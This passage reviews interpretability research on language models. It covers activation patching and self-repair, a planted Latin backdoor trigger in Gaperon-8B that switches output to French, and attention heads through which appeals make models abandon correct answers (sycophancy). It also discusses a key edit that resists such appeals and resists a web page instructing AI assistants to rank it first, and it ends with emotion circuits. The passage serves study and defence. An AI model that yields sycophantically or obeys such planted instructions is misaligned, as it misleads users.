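Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, ran both kinds of test on Gaperon-8B. Its developers had planted a trigger during training, nine tokens of Latin that make the model switch from English to French. Kulumba and colleagues destroyed the trigger by replacing its embeddings with random noise, then restored one activation at a time and measured

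$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupt}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

where $D$ is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. Restoring the MLP in the last layer recovered about 62% of the effect. In the early layers, where the model assembles the trigger, no head recovered more than about 3%, and the top ten together recovered 20% to 25%. Patching can therefore also find that a behaviour has no small set of heads behind it, at least at one stage of the computation.

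Between these stages, probes for French mostly classified the activations as English, even though corrupting the last token position at any layer stopped the switch. The model was using a signal that the probes didn't detect, whereas the earlier failures involved directions that a probe could read but the model didn't seem to use. Choosing sites by probe accuracy could therefore lead an experimenter to skip these layers. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is orthogonal to the natural direction for French. Their evidence for this is weak, because they found no stable direction for French in many of these layers, but the causal result doesn't depend on that claim. Corrupting the last token position also damaged the model's other abilities, so this site is necessary for the switch but far from specific to it.

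### When other components compensate

A low necessity score can mean that a component does nothing, or that other components took over when the experimenter removed it. In GPT-2, heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output in the task with Mary and John. When Kevin Wang and colleagues removed these heads in a 2023 study, other heads, called backup name movers, copied the name instead. McGrath and colleagues named this kind of self-repair the Hydra effect the same year.

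Self-repair can turn a ranking upside down. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the backup heads had a necessity score of 0.74 and the primary heads only 0.14. They then repeated the test while holding components downstream of the patched heads at their original values, so that these couldn't compensate. The primary heads now scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. (The backups can't be entirely idle in the intact model, or patching them alone would have changed nothing.)

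Blocking compensation everywhere doesn't reliably improve the search for components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues built a method that scores sets of heads together and can hold downstream heads fixed. Fixing all the downstream heads made the resulting circuits worse on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3 it made them more specific to the task but otherwise worse. Scoring heads in sets was more useful, because a set containing both a primary head and its backup shows their joint effect.

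Self-repair is less of a problem when a method patches a concept in, because the experimenter isn't removing anything that a backup could replace. Later components may still counteract the change, as Saadatinia and colleagues argue in the case of steering.

### Activations the model never produces

Ablation can also break a model for reasons unrelated to the concept. Part of a head's output may be roughly the same on every input, and later layers may rely on that part. Setting the output to zero removes it along with anything the head contributes to the concept. Using random noise instead is no safer. Kulumba and colleagues note that too little noise leaves the model able to recover the right answer, while too much can disrupt its general abilities.

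This is the main argument for patching with values from a real contrasting input, as Mueller and colleagues do, because each component then takes only values it would produce on a real input. The combination of values across components can still be unnatural. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the middle-layer MLPs one at a time, most appeared to work against French, by 5% to 20%. They attribute this to a mismatch between the restored activation and the corrupted ones around it, and don't conclude that these MLPs suppress French.

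Makelov, Lange and Nanda described a subtler problem in 2023. Researchers often patch only one direction within an activation, to isolate a single concept. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can produce an effect through a pathway that is normally dormant. Take an activation with two coordinates. The first follows the concept, but nothing downstream reads it. The second drives the output, but is zero on every normal input. The original activation is $(0, 0)$ and the contrasting one is $(2, 0)$. Patching the whole activation has no effect, because only the unread coordinate changes. But patching along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

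$$(0,0) + \big[v \cdot (2, 0)\big]\,v = (1, 1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, and the output changes. The diagonal direction appears to carry the concept's causal influence, although the model never uses it that way. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and reported examples in real language models.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition was too broad because it would also count reasonable explanations as illusions. They argued that the examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The method in dispute, distributed alignment search, trains a set of directions so that patching them changes the output as intended. It later did best overall in the part of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark that tests for individual concepts. But that test also patches along chosen directions, so directions that act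 through a dormant pathway could pass it too. It is useful to patch the whole component as well, since a result is suspect if one direction has a larger effect than the whole.

Steering can have the same problem. A vector may control the model well by activating a dormant pathway, but that would not show that the model normally uses this pathway to express the concept.

### Which localisation methods hold up

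Mueller and colleagues compared methods for finding circuits on four models. Each method ranks either components or the connections between them, called edges. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked ones as a circuit $C$, patches everything else with values from the contrasting input, and calculates how much of the behaviour survives:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

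Here $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything patched. A circuit that matches the full model has $f = 1$. One summary score averages the distance of $f$ from 1 across circuit sizes, so a lower score is better.

Attribution patching on edges, with gradients averaged over points between the two inputs, did best overall. Its distance from 1 was between 0.00 and 0.22, compared with about 0.7 for random rankings. A method that follows similarities between activations, without intervening, had distances from 0.22 to 0.83. However, *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) reports results comparable to gradient methods from geometry alone, so interventions may not always be necessary. Patching with contrasting inputs also found better circuits than replacing activations with their averages, though the benchmark somewhat favours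 contrasting inputs because it uses them to test circuits.

Exact patching of edges did surprisingly badly in some cases. Its distance was 0.02 for indirect object identification in GPT-2, but 0.49 for the same task in Qwen-2.5. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, it ranked the true edges worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. The method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and the effects of changing single edges may not predict the effect of changing many together.

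For steering, heads matter more than edges, and exact patching does much better on heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared rankings of heads on five tasks in each of three models. They measured faithfulness as above, necessity as the share of the task effect lost when the circuit is patched, and specificity as necessity minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. The averages give more weight to small circuits, and higher values are better in every column.

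| Method for ranking heads | Necessity | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Attribution patching with averaged gradients | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Learned mask (Arora and colleagues) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Learned sets (Vaidyanathan and colleagues) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

The method that allows for interactions between heads barely outperforms patching them one at a time, unless its settings are tuned for each task. Self-repair occurs, but it doesn't seem to ruin the simpler method's ranking on these tasks. Keeping the sign of the effect matters more. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by effect size alone, which mixes heads that support the behaviour with heads that oppose it, exact patching's necessity score fell from 0.64 to 0.56.

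An edge's sign can also vary from one example to the next. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. One team resampled the data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable, as part of a method whose circuits were among the closest to the full model on most of the tasks the team entered. Another team did well by combining the scores of several methods.

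The ranking of methods depends heavily on the summary score. The benchmark's other score averages $f$ itself, so circuits score higher if they favour the correct answer *more* strongly than the full model does. A perfect copy of the model would score about 1, but Arora and colleagues lead the public leaderboard for this score with 5.6, and the runner-up has 1.95. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit and gives too much weight to large circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how closely circuits match the full model. On that test, their own circuits earned 9.1 out of a possible 12, and those released by Arora and colleagues earned 1.0.

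A method can also find heads that are necessary for a behaviour but not specific to it. On Qwen3, attribution patching with averaged gradients matched the strongest methods on necessity in four of five tasks. But on three of the five, removing the heads it selected damaged the other tasks more than the target task. The same heads repeatedly ranked near the top for different tasks, which suggests that they perform general functions that many behaviours rely on. Steering these heads could strengthen a concept but also disturb many other behaviours.

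## The attention heads through which a model is persuaded

Persuasion is a good test of whether patching can find heads that are specific to one behaviour, because several groups traced it in 2026 from the words of the prompt to the model's answer. All of the circuits they traced concern how an argument in the prompt changes the model's answer. No published work seems to trace a model's own persuasive writing to particular heads or neurons, and the heads that let an argument sway a model needn't be involved in composing one.

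### Finding the decision heads

Sun and colleagues used 489 factual questions with four answer options. For each question, they used nine short appeals for the same wrong answer, three logical, three emotional, and three based on credibility. Each persuasive prompt has one of these appeals just before the options, and the matching clean prompt has a neutral sentence in its place. Both prompts begin with an instruction to put factual accuracy ahead of agreeing with the user. Even so, the appeals made the models abandon many of the answers they had got right, from 34% for Gemma-3-12B to 63% for OLMo-2-7B, with Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-4B in between.

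To find where this happens, Sun and colleagues ran the persuasive prompt and replaced one component's output at a time with its output from the clean run. A component's restoration score is the average gain in the probability of the correct option:

$$R(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p_{\text{correct}}(\text{persuasive run with } c \text{ from the clean run}) - p_{\text{correct}}(\text{persuasive run})\,\big]$$

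This tests whether a component is necessary for the appeal to work, not whether it is sufficient.

Most components scored close to zero. In Llama-3, head 24 of layer 17 scored 47 percentage points, and the next best head scored 12. In Gemma-3, the top two heads scored 66 and 12. Sun and colleagues call the leading heads *decision heads*. In Qwen3, the top three heads scored 36, 28 and 22, and they kept two of them. Patching those two together gained 80 points, more than the sum of their separate scores. Each patch alone raises the correct option's logit by 7 or 8, but the option's probability hardly changes until its logit is close to the wrong option's. Scores based on probability can therefore understate the effect of a head that provides half of the logit increase needed.

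These scores come only from examples where the appeal moved the model from the correct answer to the intended wrong one, with a clear margin both times. In Llama-3, 277 of 1,179 pairs of question and appeal met this condition. So the scores show where an appeal acts when it works, but are little help in explaining why other appeals fail.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) had already shown that replacing the whole activation at one critical layer can suppress or induce agreement with a user's wrong opinion. But the residual stream at a late layer may already contain the chosen answer, in which case the patch only copies that answer into the new run. Intervening on a single head lets researchers test what that head contributes.

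### Four options as four corners

Three directions capture 85% of the variation in the output of Llama-3's decision head, and a fourth adds less than 2%. In this three-dimensional space, the outputs form four clusters, one for each option, near the corners of a tetrahedron. Any four points fit in three dimensions, so this shape is less informative than the finding that the rest of the head's output hardly matters. When Sun and colleagues patched only these three directions, the correct option gained 50 points, and when they patched everything else, it gained nothing.

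The head's output jumps from the correct option's corner to the wrong option's when an appeal succeeds, and stays where it was when an appeal fails. Sun and colleagues conclude that persuasion switches the answer abruptly rather than gradually eroding the model's confidence. Their sample may exaggerate how abrupt the switch is, because the plotted examples seem to have passed the same filter for clear margins. That would remove the near ties, where intermediate positions are most likely.

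### The head copies whatever it attends to

An appeal could change either what a decision head copies from each option or which option it attends to. To separate these effects, Sun and colleagues first passed the average representation of each option through the head's value and output matrices. The result pointed in almost the same direction as the head's output when the model picks that option (cosine similarity above 0.99 in Llama-3), so the head seems to copy rather than compute. They then patched in only the attention pattern from the clean run, leaving everything the head could copy at its persuaded values. This recovered 42 of the 47 points in Llama-3. For the five decision heads across the four models, attention alone accounted for about 70% to 89% of the full effect.

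What decides where the head looks? An attention score compares a query, computed from the position that reads, with a key, computed from the position it reads from. Here the reader is the final token, $T$, and the head mostly reads the newline at the end of each option. Sun and colleagues fitted one direction on each side, $u_q$ and $u_k$, so that

$$h_T^{\top} W_{QK}\, h_j \;\approx\; (u_q^{\top} h_T)\,\cdot\,(u_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_k)\,\cdot\,(u_k^{\top} h_j)$$

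The formula omits positional encoding, which had little effect on which option the head attended to most. Only the last factor, $u_k^{\top} h_j$, varies between options, so the option with the highest value gets the most attention. This value is called the *option-routing feature*.

To test it, they erased the feature from all the keys and then added a fixed amount of it to the key of one option, trying each of the four in turn. If this had no effect, the model would choose that option 25% of the time. Adding eight standard deviations produced the rates in the last column below. The rate stayed at 25% when they used random directions, and when they added the feature to what the head copies instead of to its keys.

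| Model and decision head | Gain from patching the whole output (points) | Gain from patching attention only (points) | Chooses the steered option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, layer 17, head 24 | 47 | 42 | 56% |
| Gemma-3, layer 29, head 11 | 66 | 57 | 76% |
| OLMo-2, layer 18, head 19 | 36 | 27 | 88% |
| Qwen3, layer 24, head 29 | 28 | 20 | 90% (both heads together) |
| Qwen3, layer 24, head 31 | 36 | 28 | 90% (both heads together) |

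The feature can clearly control the choice. But a push of eight standard deviations is probably well outside the range that an ordinary prompt produces, and even then Llama-3 made the intended choice only slightly more than half the time. Patching in the attention pattern from a real clean run is better evidence of how the model normally works.

### How an appeal changes the options

Something earlier in the network must write the routing feature onto the option tokens. To find it, Sun and colleagues made a third kind of prompt by removing the wrong answer's name from the appeal. For example, "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator", while the options stayed the same. They kept the prompts that the model answered correctly. They then patched attention outputs between these and the prompts with the original appeal, one layer at a time and only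 at the option tokens.

Patching a small group of middle layers, mostly several layers before the decision heads, changed both the answer and the routing feature. When Sun and colleagues held the decision heads' attention fixed during the patch, much of the effect on the answer disappeared. Copying only the changed attention patterns into a fresh run reproduced much of the effect. This is good evidence that the earlier layers act through the decision heads' attention.

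For each model they also patched eight earlier heads together. The table shows what share of the gap in the correct option's probability each patch closed.

| Model | Adding the appeal's influence | Removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 72% | 46% |
| Gemma-3 | 12% | 63% |
| OLMo-2 | 66% | 55% |
| Qwen3 | 32% | 26% |

So this link is weaker than the later ones, especially in Qwen3. In Gemma-3, the eight heads are important for an appeal's success but far from sufficient for it.

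Sun and colleagues describe these heads as reading persuasive keywords. They chose the heads partly for attending to the appeal, so the informative result is which words in it the heads attend to. From the text of the wrong option, the heads put 29% of their attention to the appeal on that option's name, which made up only 5.5% of the appeal's tokens. From the newline that ends the option, where the decision heads attend, the persuasion heads attended mostly to punctuation and other words.

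So the "keyword" is mainly the name of the answer the user is arguing for, and the model may just be matching names. Sun and colleagues tested this with appeals that describe the answer without naming it, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus. Persuasion became less effective, falling from 47% to 34% in Llama-3 and from 54% to 27% in Qwen3, but the same decision heads still had the largest effects. They didn't repeat the search for earlier heads with these appeals, so it's unclear whether those heads also handle descriptions.

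The quality of the argument may matter less than the answer it endorses. In a small case study, *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B attended far more to the conclusion of an argument than to the reasons for it. Masking only the words stating the conclusion stopped the argument from persuading the model.

### An edit to the keys

If persuasion works by redirecting attention, a small correction to the keys might resist it. Sun and colleagues froze each model and trained a correction for its decision heads alone:

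$$W_K h \;\rightarrow\; W_K h + B\,(A^{\top} h)$$

Here $A$ picks out two features of each token's activation and $B$ converts them into a change to the key. The corrected keys affect only the decision heads' attention from the final token. Training rewarded more attention to the correct option than to the wrong one, correct answers despite the appeal, and unchanged answers on clean prompts.

They trained a separate correction for a task in which the model picks the best of four web pages for a search query. One page ends with an instruction telling AI assistants to rank it first. This is closer to prompt injection than to persuasion, although the decision heads are among the most influential heads here too. The results on held-out questions were as follows.

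| Model | Correct despite an appeal | Clean answers unchanged | Chooses the page with the instruction | Choices unchanged without an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 54% → 75% | 95% | 84% → 37% | 75% |
| Gemma-3 | 68% → 80% | 96% | 52% → 23% | 82% |
| OLMo-2 | 49% → 90% | 96% | 47% → 2% | 68% |
| Qwen3 | 52% → 75% | 95% | 52% → 20% | 79% |

The choice of heads matters a great deal, since the same training applied to random heads in the same layer changed accuracy under persuasion by less than one point. Reversing the sign of the correction made the models much easier to persuade, and accuracy fell to between 7% and 37%. When Sun and colleagues trained the correction on two of the three kinds of appeal, accuracy on the third also rose, by 8.5 to 45 points.

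The edit seems to change few answers to clean factual questions, but the test was small. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 28 to 47 questions, with one or two changed answers in each. The edit changed far more of the models' choices of web page, between 18% and 32%, even though no page contained an instruction. A changed choice isn't necessarily worse, because it was compared with the original model's choice, not with a known best page. Still, this is a large side effect for an edit to one or two heads. Sun and colleagues had allowed up to a quarter of such choices to change when they selected the final version of each correction.

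A larger gap in the evidence is that Sun and colleagues never tested the edit on context that the model should believe. Every appeal in training and testing argued for a wrong answer. An edit that made the model avoid whichever option the user recommends would therefore do well on every test of persuasion, and also on clean prompts, where the user recommends nothing. The probes used to motivate the edit have the same problem. They could distinguish correct options from the appeals' targets with 81% to 90% accuracy, but every target was both wrong and recommended, so the probes may detect the recommendation rather than the error. Testing the edit on appeals for the correct answer would resolve much of this uncertainty.

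### Do these heads carry persuasion or only the choice of option?

One of Sun and colleagues' experiments suggests that the decision heads handle good evidence as well as bad. They used BBQ, a set of questions in which a short context leaves the answer open, so the right response is that it cannot be determined. A longer version adds the fact that settles the question. When they patched the output of Llama-3's decision head from the longer version into the shorter one, the model changed to the answer supported by the missing fact in 45% of cases. This head had the largest average effect of any in Llama-3. Gemma-3's decision head also ranked first and changed 47% of answers. In Qwen3, the two decision heads ranked first and third but changed only 6% and 1% of answers, because the model already had a much stronger preference for "cannot be determined".

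So an edit that makes these heads less responsive to context could also make the model worse at learning from it. The mechanism also doesn't depend on persuasion. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues found heads in DeepMind's Chinchilla model that, on ordinary multiple-choice questions, attend from the final token to the end of the correct answer's text. Sun and colleagues consider their decision heads closely related to these.

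In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) separate the two roles more directly. Sycophantic agreement means giving up a correct answer to match what the user believes. They patched heads from a plain prompt into two others, one where the user states a wrong opinion and one with no opinion but with the letters of two options swapped, so that the right answer changes from, say, D to B. A head that matters in both cases helps the model answer questions in general, while one that matters only in the first carries information about the opinion.

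In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads from layer 17 onward were general-purpose. Their effects with and without a stated user opinion were closely correlated (r = 0.85). The effects of earlier heads were only weakly correlated (r = 0.26), and some of these heads had large effects only when the user had stated an opinion. Chen and colleagues call these *opinion heads*. Ablating a small set of them removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and left accuracy on plain questions largely intact. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

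This matters for choosing where to intervene. Sun and colleagues ranked heads by how much of the correct answer each one restores, which favours heads that deliver an answer regardless of what it is. The opinion heads look like a more selective target, although ablating them would presumably remove correct opinions as readily as wrong ones.

Chen and colleagues also object that Sun and colleagues narrowed the earlier stage down only to a band of layers and didn't confirm which heads carry the signal. A revised version of the paper partly answers this by patching eight heads together. The patches replace everything those heads write to the option tokens, so they don't show that the heads are specific to persuasion.

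*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found that heads important for sycophancy also tend to be important for lying, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.93 across three models. Chen and colleagues suspect that these heads track truthfulness more generally, because the search compared correct opinions with incorrect ones.

### Other prompts and other kinds of pressure

The route through the option tokens depends on the order of the prompt. Sun and colleagues put the appeal before the options, so the option tokens can attend to it and pick up the routing feature. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the user lets the model answer first, then disagrees and proposes another option. This objection comes after the option tokens, so it cannot change them and has to influence the choice through later positions, such as the final token. The model still switched to the user's option,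 and eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the opinion came in a single message. The routing feature therefore can't be the only way to redirect an answer, and a key edit that detects traces of the appeal in the option tokens would detect none here.

When the user only asked "Are you sure?", without naming an answer, just four of the top ten early heads were the same. Several of the heads specific to this case encoded the model's original answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also found sycophancy concentrated in a few heads of Gemma-3, mostly in the middle layers, though it located them with probes.

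The late heads overlap widely across prompts that do point to a particular option. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four such cues: a suggested answer, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an earlier example with the wrong label. In three of five models, patching the same eight heads undid 69% to 92% of the changed answers, compared with at most 8% for random heads. Since an irrelevant fact gives little reason to choose an option, this again suggests that these heads respond to anything that singles one out.

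The heads were present before the models were trained as assistants. When Gupta and colleagues copied the heads' query and output weights from the base version of a model into its assistant version, the assistant followed cues about as often as before. Later training seems to change how the model uses the heads. In two models, the final stage of reinforcement learning made cues more effective. For suggested answers, swapping only the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions before and after this stage moved each version 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level of cue-following. This fits the finding that persuasion mainly affects where heads attend.

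All of this evidence comes from open models, and Sun and colleagues tested the components involved in persuasion only in models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, using multiple-choice answers. The opinion heads seem to work beyond that format. On trivia questions without options, Chen and colleagues found eight of the same top ten heads, though they measured only the first token of a short answer. Gupta and colleagues report that their circuit plays only a modest role in sycophancy when models answer freely. The two results are compatible if the early heads carry an opinion in either format, while many of the late heads are specific to choosing among listed options.

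## Neurons and heads behind emotional expression

Sun and colleagues traced heads that affect how a model responds to an argument it reads. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the emotions a model expresses in what it writes. They ranked the neurons and heads of Llama-3.2-3B by how much each contributes to six emotions (anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust), then induced each emotion by changing a few hundred of them.

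### Six emotions from the same events

To hold everything but the emotion constant, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 160 neutral everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and told it not to use explicit emotion words. Llama replied to each of the resulting 480 events six times, each time under a system prompt such as "Always reply in anger". The same procedure produced a second set of 480 events for testing.

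The researchers computed the emotion directions from activations at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins. For each event, they subtracted the mean activation across the six emotions, which removes whatever the six runs share, including the event itself. They then averaged the remainder for each emotion over all events, subtracted the overall mean, and scaled the result to length one. This gave one direction per emotion after each attention block and each MLP.

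The system prompts contain emotion words, although the events do not. The directions separated the six emotions perfectly even at layer 0, where the model can have done little more than process the word "anger" in its instructions. The directions may therefore partly represent an instruction to sound angry, as well as the process that makes text angry. This matters little for controlling tone, but it weakens the claim to have found a mechanism of emotional expression.

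### Ranking neurons and heads

When an MLP neuron $j$ has activation $g_j$, it adds $g_j w_j$ to the residual stream, where $w_j$ is a fixed output vector. Its contribution to the direction $v_e$ for emotion $e$ is

$$c_j = g_j\,(w_j \cdot v_e)$$

A neuron with an activation of 2 and an alignment of 0.3 contributes 0.6. Wang and colleagues averaged each neuron's contribution over the successful replies and ranked the neurons in each layer by that average.

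The ranking uses a neuron's whole activation rather than how much it changes with the emotion. A neuron that is always on and points towards anger will therefore rank highly for anger, even if it is just as active when the model is told to be sad.

Attention heads are ranked by how much an emotion score falls when their output is set to zero. The score $s$ is the projection of the residual stream onto the emotion direction just after attention, and $s'$ is the same score recomputed with one head's output set to zero. The heads with the most negative $\Delta s = s' - s$ rank first.

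They tested both rankings on the held-out events by zeroing the top $k$ units in every layer at once and adding up the emotion scores across layers. In Llama, zeroing the top two to four neurons per layer sharply lowered the score, which then levelled off as $k$ rose to 128. Heads showed the same pattern, with most of the drop coming from the first few. Zeroing random units had very little effect on the score.

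Part of this result follows from the ranking method. Zeroing a neuron subtracts exactly $c_j$ from its own layer's score, so zeroing the neurons with the largest contributions must lower the total. The experiment still shows that the contributions are concentrated and that the ranking carries over to new events. But it measures activations, so it cannot show whether the text would become less emotional.

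Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and reported the same pattern, but their numbers look different. The table shows the fall in emotion score, averaged over the six emotions.

| Neurons zeroed per layer | Top-ranked neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 214 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 298 | 0.8 |
| 32 | 472 | 3 |
| 128 | 632 | 10 |
| 512 | 807 | 42 |

The top neurons matter far more than random ones, but the score keeps falling by roughly another 70 to 95 each time the number of neurons doubles. The first four neurons account for about a third of the fall at 128 neurons and about a quarter of the fall at 512.

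The evidence for the ranking of Qwen's heads was weaker. Zeroing the top head in every layer lowered the score by 107 on average, less than the 129 from zeroing a random head in every layer. The top heads had a clearly larger effect than random ones only when more were zeroed (512 against 323 at eight heads per layer). Much of the effect of zeroing random heads probably comes from the general damage that zeroing can do.

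Adding emotion separated the chosen units from random ones more cleanly. Wang and colleagues removed the emotion instruction from the prompt and raised each chosen unit's activation by the usual difference between its value for the target emotion and its average across all six emotions. In Qwen, doing this to the top head in each layer raised the score by 43, compared with 1 for a random head. This test also limits the influence of neurons that are always on, because their activation hardly differs between emotions and so almost nothing is added to them.

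### From ranked parts to a circuit

The rankings compare units within a layer, but don't say how many to take from each layer. To decide this, Wang and colleagues first defined a reference direction for each emotion by averaging its directions over layers 21 to 25, where they are nearly parallel. They then pushed the output of one attention or MLP block at a time along its local emotion direction, and measured how far the model's final hidden state moved along the reference direction:

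$$I = \frac{(h'_{\text{final}} - h_{\text{final}}) \cdot v_{\text{ref}}}{\text{size of the push}}$$

Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers and so 56 such blocks. The circuit for each emotion contains 560 components, an average of ten per block. Each block contributes a minimum number of components, and the rest are divided among the blocks in proportion to $I$. The components from each block are its highest-ranked neurons or heads.

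To induce an emotion without an emotion instruction in the prompt, they add the same emotion differences as before to every component of the circuit at the last token position.

This is a circuit in a looser sense than those in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, which must reproduce a behaviour while everything outside them is patched. Wang and colleagues chose each component for its effect within its own layer and did not test whether the components pass signals to one another.

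The circuits for different emotions shared few neurons (an overlap of 0.056) but many heads (0.454). The paper's interpretation is that shared attention pathways feed emotion-specific neurons. However, Llama-3.2-3B has only 24 heads per layer. If each circuit included about ten heads per layer, ten being the average number of components per block, unrelated selections of heads would also overlap substantially.

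### Prompting, steering and the circuit

Wang and colleagues compared the circuit with prompting and with residual-stream steering. For steering, they added the emotion direction to the whole stream at the last token of the user's message, in layers 11 to 20:

$$h' = h + 8\,\mathrm{RMS}(h)\,v_e$$

Here RMS is the root mean square of the stream's values, so each push is about a seventh as long as the stream vector. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the style of each reply matched the target emotion, with some manual checking. The table gives the percentage of replies that matched on the held-out events.

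| Emotion | Llama: prompt | Llama: steering | Llama: circuit | Qwen: prompt | Qwen: steering | Qwen: circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 100.0 | 93.3 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 0.6 | 18.3 |
| Sadness | 99.8 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 87.3 | 4.9 | 56.7 |
| Happiness | 97.5 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 |
| Fear | 99.6 | 96.9 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
| Surprise | 97.5 | 67.7 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 92.6 | 94.8 |
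| Disgust | 99.4 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 3.7 | 100.0 |
| Mean | 98.96 | 91.22 | 99.65 | 91.7 | 32.5 | 66.2 |

In Llama, the circuit beats prompting by 0.69 percentage points, or about 10 failures in 2,880 replies instead of 30. A slightly lenient or strict judge could account for a difference that small. The circuit beats steering by more, but nearly two thirds of that gap comes from one emotion, surprise.

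The steering baseline used a single strength and a single range of layers, and a different combination might have done better on surprise. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), which collected human ratings of emotionally steered text, notes that the effect of a given strength depends heavily on how many layers receive the vector. The circuit intervention changes only selected components, but it does so across all 28 layers, whereas the steering was applied to ten. The comparison therefore cannot show that selecting components caused the improvement.

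The results are much less favourable for Qwen, where prompting beat the circuit by 25 points even though the circuit ran at twice the strength used in Llama. The accuracy of over 99% claimed in the lay summary of *Do LLMs “Feel”?* applies only to Llama-3.2-3B.

The Qwen results, however, are the study's best evidence for component-level intervention. Steering almost never produced disgust, while the circuit produced it every time. The circuit also outperformed steering on sadness and fear, but by less. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes Qwen harder to steer towards negative emotions. But Qwen expressed anger 96% of the time when asked to, so its training doesn't prevent it from writing angrily. Steering at the wrong layers or too weakly would explain the failure equally well, and Wang and colleagues don't report steering at double strength.

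None of these figures measures selectivity. The judge was given the target emotion and the reply, and assessed only whether the style matched, so a reply could pass even if it ignored the event or made little sense. Wang and colleagues describe the circuit's replies as natural and print some examples, but report no measure of fluency, relevance or performance on other tasks for any of the three methods.

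### Components that recognise emotion

Most other studies of emotion at this level ask a model to name the emotion in a text, so the components they identify may differ from the ones that produce emotional writing. These studies' results are also less consistent.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) patched last-token activations from a description of one emotion into a description of another, five neighbouring layers at a time, and checked whether the model's answer changed to the first emotion. Patching attention outputs worked only in the middle of the network, around layers 9 to 11 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B, and patching MLP outputs worked in slightly later layers. Wang and colleagues call these effects unstable across layers, but Tak and colleagues found the narrow band in models from several families and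 see it as evidence that emotion processing is localised. The same layers were not critical for a control task with similar syntax.

Maheswaran and Desarkar's later study, *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* (2026), didn't find this effect. They also patched five layers at a time, but replacing attention or MLP outputs rarely changed the answer. Only patching the whole residual stream worked well. They attribute disagreements in this literature to differences in prompts and datasets.

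Neuron studies have the same difficulty. In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) recorded how often each MLP neuron fires on dialogues expressing each emotion, and selected the 1% whose firing was most concentrated on particular emotions. Zeroing the disgust neurons in Llama-3.1-8B cut accuracy on disgust from 96% to 37%. But zeroing the happiness neurons changed almost nothing, and zeroing the anger neurons slightly improved accuracy on anger. In the 70B version, zeroing the disgust neurons did not affect accuracy on disgust, while zeroing the surprise neurons cut accuracy on surprise from 93% to 74%. Zeroing only the surprise neurons in the lower layers cut it by 4 points, and zeroing only those in the middle layers cut it by 10.

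Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, applied essentially the same selection rule to the same 8B model with a different set of dialogues. This time, zeroing the disgust neurons raised accuracy on disgust by 3.5 points. Accuracy rose for five of the six emotions, all except surprise. The large effect on disgust therefore seems to depend on the data used to find and test the neurons. Maheswaran and Desarkar found a likely reason. Each dataset yielded 100 to 200 emotion neurons per layer, but only about ten were the same across datasets. The emotion linked to a neuron could also change with the prompt.

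Zheng and colleagues suspect self-repair and propose weakening the neurons instead of zeroing them. Their method lowered accuracy on each emotion by 8 to 14 points. But it also selects neurons differently, taking the top 10%, and it keeps raising the selection threshold and the strength of the intervention as long as accuracy on a development set hasn't fallen. Tuning of this kind will usually produce a drop in accuracy, and the comparison includes no random neurons tuned in the same way, so the result is little evidence about whether these neurons have a special role in emotion.

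Residual-stream directions look more stable than individual neurons. Maheswaran and Desarkar used directions from one dataset to distinguish emotions in others with little loss of accuracy. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) recovered much of the structure of Claude's emotion vectors in Gemma-2-27B, including the axis from unpleasant to pleasant. Both results concern directions, so they don't replicate Wang and colleagues' circuit.

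### Does a patch carry the emotion itself?

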